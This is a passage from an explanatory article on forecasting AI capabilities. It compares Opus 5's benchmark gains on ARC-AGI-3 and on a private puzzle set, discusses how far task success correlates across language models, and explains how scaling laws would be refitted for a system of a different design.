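Training on similar games may explain some of the remaining gain, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out familiar kinds of rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the ARC-AGI-3 result correctly and still have overestimated how well the next model would handle unfamiliar problems.

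### Tests on one kind of machine

Nearly all of these results come from language models with similar designs, trained on much of the same text. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models. This might mean that some tasks are hard for any machine, or only that similar machines have similar weaknesses. Testing more language models can't show which explanation is right, but testing a capable system with a different design could.

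Until then, a forecaster can't assume that METR's slope of 0.6, or the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, would apply to a new kind of AI. Hour-long tasks might be no harder for it than minute-long ones, or it might fail at things that are easy for both people and language models. Developers would also need to refit the constants in a scaling law, which they could do by training small versions of the new system at several sizes. That would give them some idea of how a large version would perform, at least on tasks where scores improve smoothly.

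People outside the company would learn this only if the developers published it. OpenAI's researchers published their scaling laws only four months before GPT-3.
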